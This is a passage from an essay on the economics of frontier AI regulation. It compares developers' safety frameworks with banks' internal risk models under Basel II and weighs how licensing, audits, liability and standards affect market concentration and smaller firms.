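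Many smaller firms would lose a supplier if rules led developers to stop releasing open-weight models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, updated November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. Developers also close their models for commercial reasons, so a decline in open-weight models would not by itself be evidence against regulation. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years but not those of Muse Spark, which it introduced in April 2026. Xu and colleagues use this as an example of a strategic choice about openness.

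Firms that build applications on other companies' models rarely have frontier duties of their own, but the rules affect them through prices and access. If Anthropic passed on a compliance bill of $100 million a year, prices would rise by about 0.3 percent at its revenue in the first half of 2026, so a customer that spends $100,000 a year would pay $300 more. Losing access would hurt that customer far more. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* describes a lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that was building legal software on Fable with Canadian developers. The company claimed that losing access threatened its existence. This is one litigant's account, reported in an investment newsletter, but it illustrates why exempting small firms from a rule does not protect them when the rule stops their supplier from serving them.

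Compliance can also tie these firms more closely to one developer. PitchBook argues that customers have built Anthropic's coding tool so deeply into their software and compliance systems that they would keep it even if a rival offered a better model. Suppose a hospital has spent $200,000 documenting how it uses one model. If switching means repeating half of that work, a rival has to offer savings of more than $100,000 to win the hospital over. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) also links switching costs to concentration in AI. These costs could raise concentration even if no small developers leave the market and developers spend very little on compliance.

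Rules that force developers to be more open could help, but Xu and colleagues show how they might backfire. In their model, a developer sells access to a company that builds an application, and a rival model arrives later. The more the customer uses the first model, the easier it is to adapt further, so the developer may charge a low fee at first to help the customer gain experience and stay. If a law forces full openness, the rival's model becomes so easy to adapt that the developer can no longer keep the customer, so it raises its fee at once. The customer then invests less in the first model, and this loss can exceed the later gain from easier switching. The problem can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model. Current laws require nothing close to full openness, so the result applies mainly to future proposals.

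### Safety frameworks and banks' risk models

The closest parallel between AI law and Basel II is that large companies measure their own risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to publish the framework that California requires. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of the AI system. Under the EU's code of practice, developers also write their own frameworks.

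| | Banks' own models under Basel II | Developers' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures the risk | The bank | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Who sets the limit | The Basel Committee, through a common formula | Mostly the developer |
| What a low estimate brings | Less capital for each loan | An earlier release or fewer safeguards |
| What smaller firms face | Standardised risk weights, usually higher | Few or no duties below the thresholds |
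| How errors come to light | Defaults on many loans | Rare incidents and outside tests |

The parallel with banks is strongest in the incentive to understate risk. German banks reported lower default probabilities once these estimates affected how much capital they had to hold, and an AI developer has a similar reason to favour tests that its model will pass. The developer also has more freedom than the banks had, because it largely chooses both the test and the limit. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models that each complete 20 percent of the tasks in a test of hacking skills. If one developer has promised to hold back any model that scores above 10 percent, and the other any model that scores above 30 percent, only the first, more cautious developer delays its release.

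Errors would also be harder to detect. Researchers could compare German banks' estimates with thousands of actual defaults, but a catastrophe caused by AI may happen once or never. The better check would be to copy the part of the German study that compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower. An outside evaluator could run the same test on every developer's model and compare the results with what each developer reported.

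The parallel with banking does not hold for concentration. Small banks had to keep the standardised weights, but small AI developers face no stricter standard rule, so a large developer gains no advantage over them by writing a framework. The advantage goes to whichever large developer sets the loosest limits. Among the German banks, those with the least capital reported the lowest probabilities of default. In AI, the developer with the most to gain from lax limits may be one that is short of money or behind its rivals. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus fits this concern, since the company expects any slowdown in frontier development to be industry-wide and does not plan to slow down alone.

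Ball's certification scheme resembles Basel II more than the present laws do, although it is meant to avoid regulatory capture. The cost of certification is largely fixed, but it protects developers against lawsuits over customers' misuse, which become more likely as use grows. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year and misuse claims cost an uncertified developer 0.5 percent of its revenue on average. Certification would then save money only for developers with revenue above $1 billion. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $5 million instead of $100 million, while one with $200 million would stay uncertified and pay 0.5 percent of its revenue. Competing certifiers might offer small developers a cheaper service, which would narrow the gap.

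### The dispute over a central regulator

Ball opposes a central regulator partly out of concern that officials would defer to AI companies that know more than they do, but observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for new rules to keep out competitors. Ball gives at least as much weight to the many groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies. A single regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check a model's output. Such rules would hurt both large and small developers.

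Vipra and Korinek are more worried about the largest developers. They point out that the heads of Google and OpenAI had both called for regulation and that, whatever their intentions, their companies could cope with it more easily than newcomers. They still want regulators to set quality and safety standards, because if the market will be concentrated anyway, customers cannot punish a careless developer by switching to another. Concentration might also make safety easier, because a developer with few rivals has less reason to rush a release. On this view, a rule that slightly increased concentration could still be worth having.

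Belfield's estimate and Ball's fears concern different kinds of regulation. Belfield gives no figures for the "small fraction" and is describing rules that mainly require developers to assess and report risks. The same paper also outlines later stages in which regulators might approve training runs in advance, decide whether a company may release a model, and allow only compliant companies to accumulate the newest chips. The main burden at that point would be waiting for permission. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, propose a middle course for Britain, a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator could require less of newcomers, but it would also settle more questions case by case, which suits companies with large legal teams.

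### Rules that would change the answer

Licensing would probably do the most to protect established companies. A newcomer that rents chips for $500 million a year and waits three months for permission to start training would pay $125 million for idle hardware, more than 80 times The Future Society's estimate for a model of 10²⁶ FLOP. An established developer can use its chips to serve customers while it waits. The newcomer could reduce the loss by renting chips only after approval, but then it might have to wait again for scarce capacity. A fixed deadline for the regulator's decision would help newcomers more than a lower licence fee.

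Mandatory outside audits would be a smaller relative burden at the frontier. A $1.8 million audit costs about 0.4 percent as much as a $500 million training programme, but 18 percent as much as a $10 million training run. Extending Illinois's audit requirement to every developer above the EU's upper threshold would therefore burden the smallest ones most, relative to their training budgets. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* also warns that companies can capture their auditors. In a market with a handful of large clients, an auditor may be more afraid of losing one of them than of losing a start-up.

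Strict liability would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. Without compulsory insurance, it could favour small companies, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose two developers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected annual cost is $10 million for a company that could pay in full, but only $50,000 for a start-up with $50 million in assets. This difference would draw risky work towards companies that cannot compensate victims. If the law required full insurance, each developer would pay a premium of at least $10 million a year, a fifth of the start-up's assets.

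Cheaper training would let more companies enter the market, but compliance would take up a larger share of their budgets. A compliance bill of $1.5 million is 0.3 percent of a $500 million programme and 15 percent of a $10 million one. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers what would happen if developers no longer relied mainly on ever larger training runs to improve their models. More companies might reach the frontier by other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, and compute thresholds could then miss important models or cover harmless ones. Longer reasoning also moves some of the cost from training to each answer, which would weaken the tendency towards natural monopoly. Caputo was writing in January 2025, and Anthropic's later contracts do not suggest that staying at the frontier has become cheap.

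Governments could also subsidise computing for smaller firms, though economic models disagree on whether this works. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that as computing gets cheaper, such subsidies help consumers more, while policies that promote price competition among firms building on AI models can start to do harm. In Xu and colleagues' model, a small subsidy sometimes benefits everyone, but it can also lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

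### Direct evidence so far

The only direct statistical study among these works, *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024), covers standards in general. Canayaz and Wang counted 5,456 standards from committees that deal with AI, many of them on subjects such as industrial data and multimedia. They tested whether companies invested more between 2017 and 2022 when committees run by their own country published more standards.

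Strong companies may both invest more and push for standards, so Canayaz and Wang needed a source of change in standards that companies did not control. They used the UN Security Council, where ten of the 15 seats rotate among countries. Committees run by the United States, Britain or France published more standards when more of their members held rotating seats, perhaps because members with those seats were readier to support a permanent member's proposals. Canayaz and Wang then measured how investment changed with the additional standards. Using the same method, they found no effect in countries that run committees but have no permanent seat, which is consistent with this explanation.

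Canayaz and Wang report that a 100 percent increase in standards raises capital spending by 0.50 percent and research and development (R&D) by 1.65 percent. Veldkamp (2024), in *Crafting an AI Compass*, a set of comments on the paper, asks whether effects that small matter. However, the study measures spending as a share of a company's assets, so the estimates imply that doubling the number of standards adds about 1.1 percent of assets to R&D, which averages 5.3 percent. That would raise the average company's R&D by a fifth, which is surprisingly large. The estimate for privacy standards is even harder to believe, because it implies that doubling them would cut R&D by more than the average company spends. One reason for caution is that the method relies on changes in only three countries over six years.

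Veldkamp also suggests that companies may have postponed investment while committees were writing the standards and then caught up, and that the gains may have come at the expense of companies in other countries. Either would mean that standards shifted investment over time or between countries without increasing the total.

The results differed greatly by type of standard. Standards on machine learning methods were associated with more investment, while those from the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which gives general guidance, were associated with less. Safety and accountability standards had no statistically significant effect. These last two types are closer to frontier AI rules than a standard for exchanging factory data is, so the positive overall result is weak evidence about the effects of safety rules.

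Canayaz and Wang do not measure market concentration. They mention in a footnote that AI standards benefited younger companies more than older ones, but they do not show the results. This finding would count against the idea that standards protect incumbents. They also warn that large companies could get their patents written into a standard and then collect royalties from everyone who uses it.

Events since the laws took effect are hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over a period that included the start of the EU's duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 and of SB 53 in January 2026. The laws did not stop this covered company from growing very quickly, but its growth could have many causes and does not show how newcomers fared. Meta's best-known refusal to release a model in the EU dates from 2024, before the duties began, so it reflects what the company expected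 from European rules more than the cost of complying with them.

A better test would be whether developers stop just short of a threshold, as US banks did at $10 billion in assets. If the duties are costly, unusually many models should fall slightly below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP and unusually few slightly above. Even a strong effect would be hard to detect, because few models are known to exceed the American threshold and many developers keep their training compute secret.
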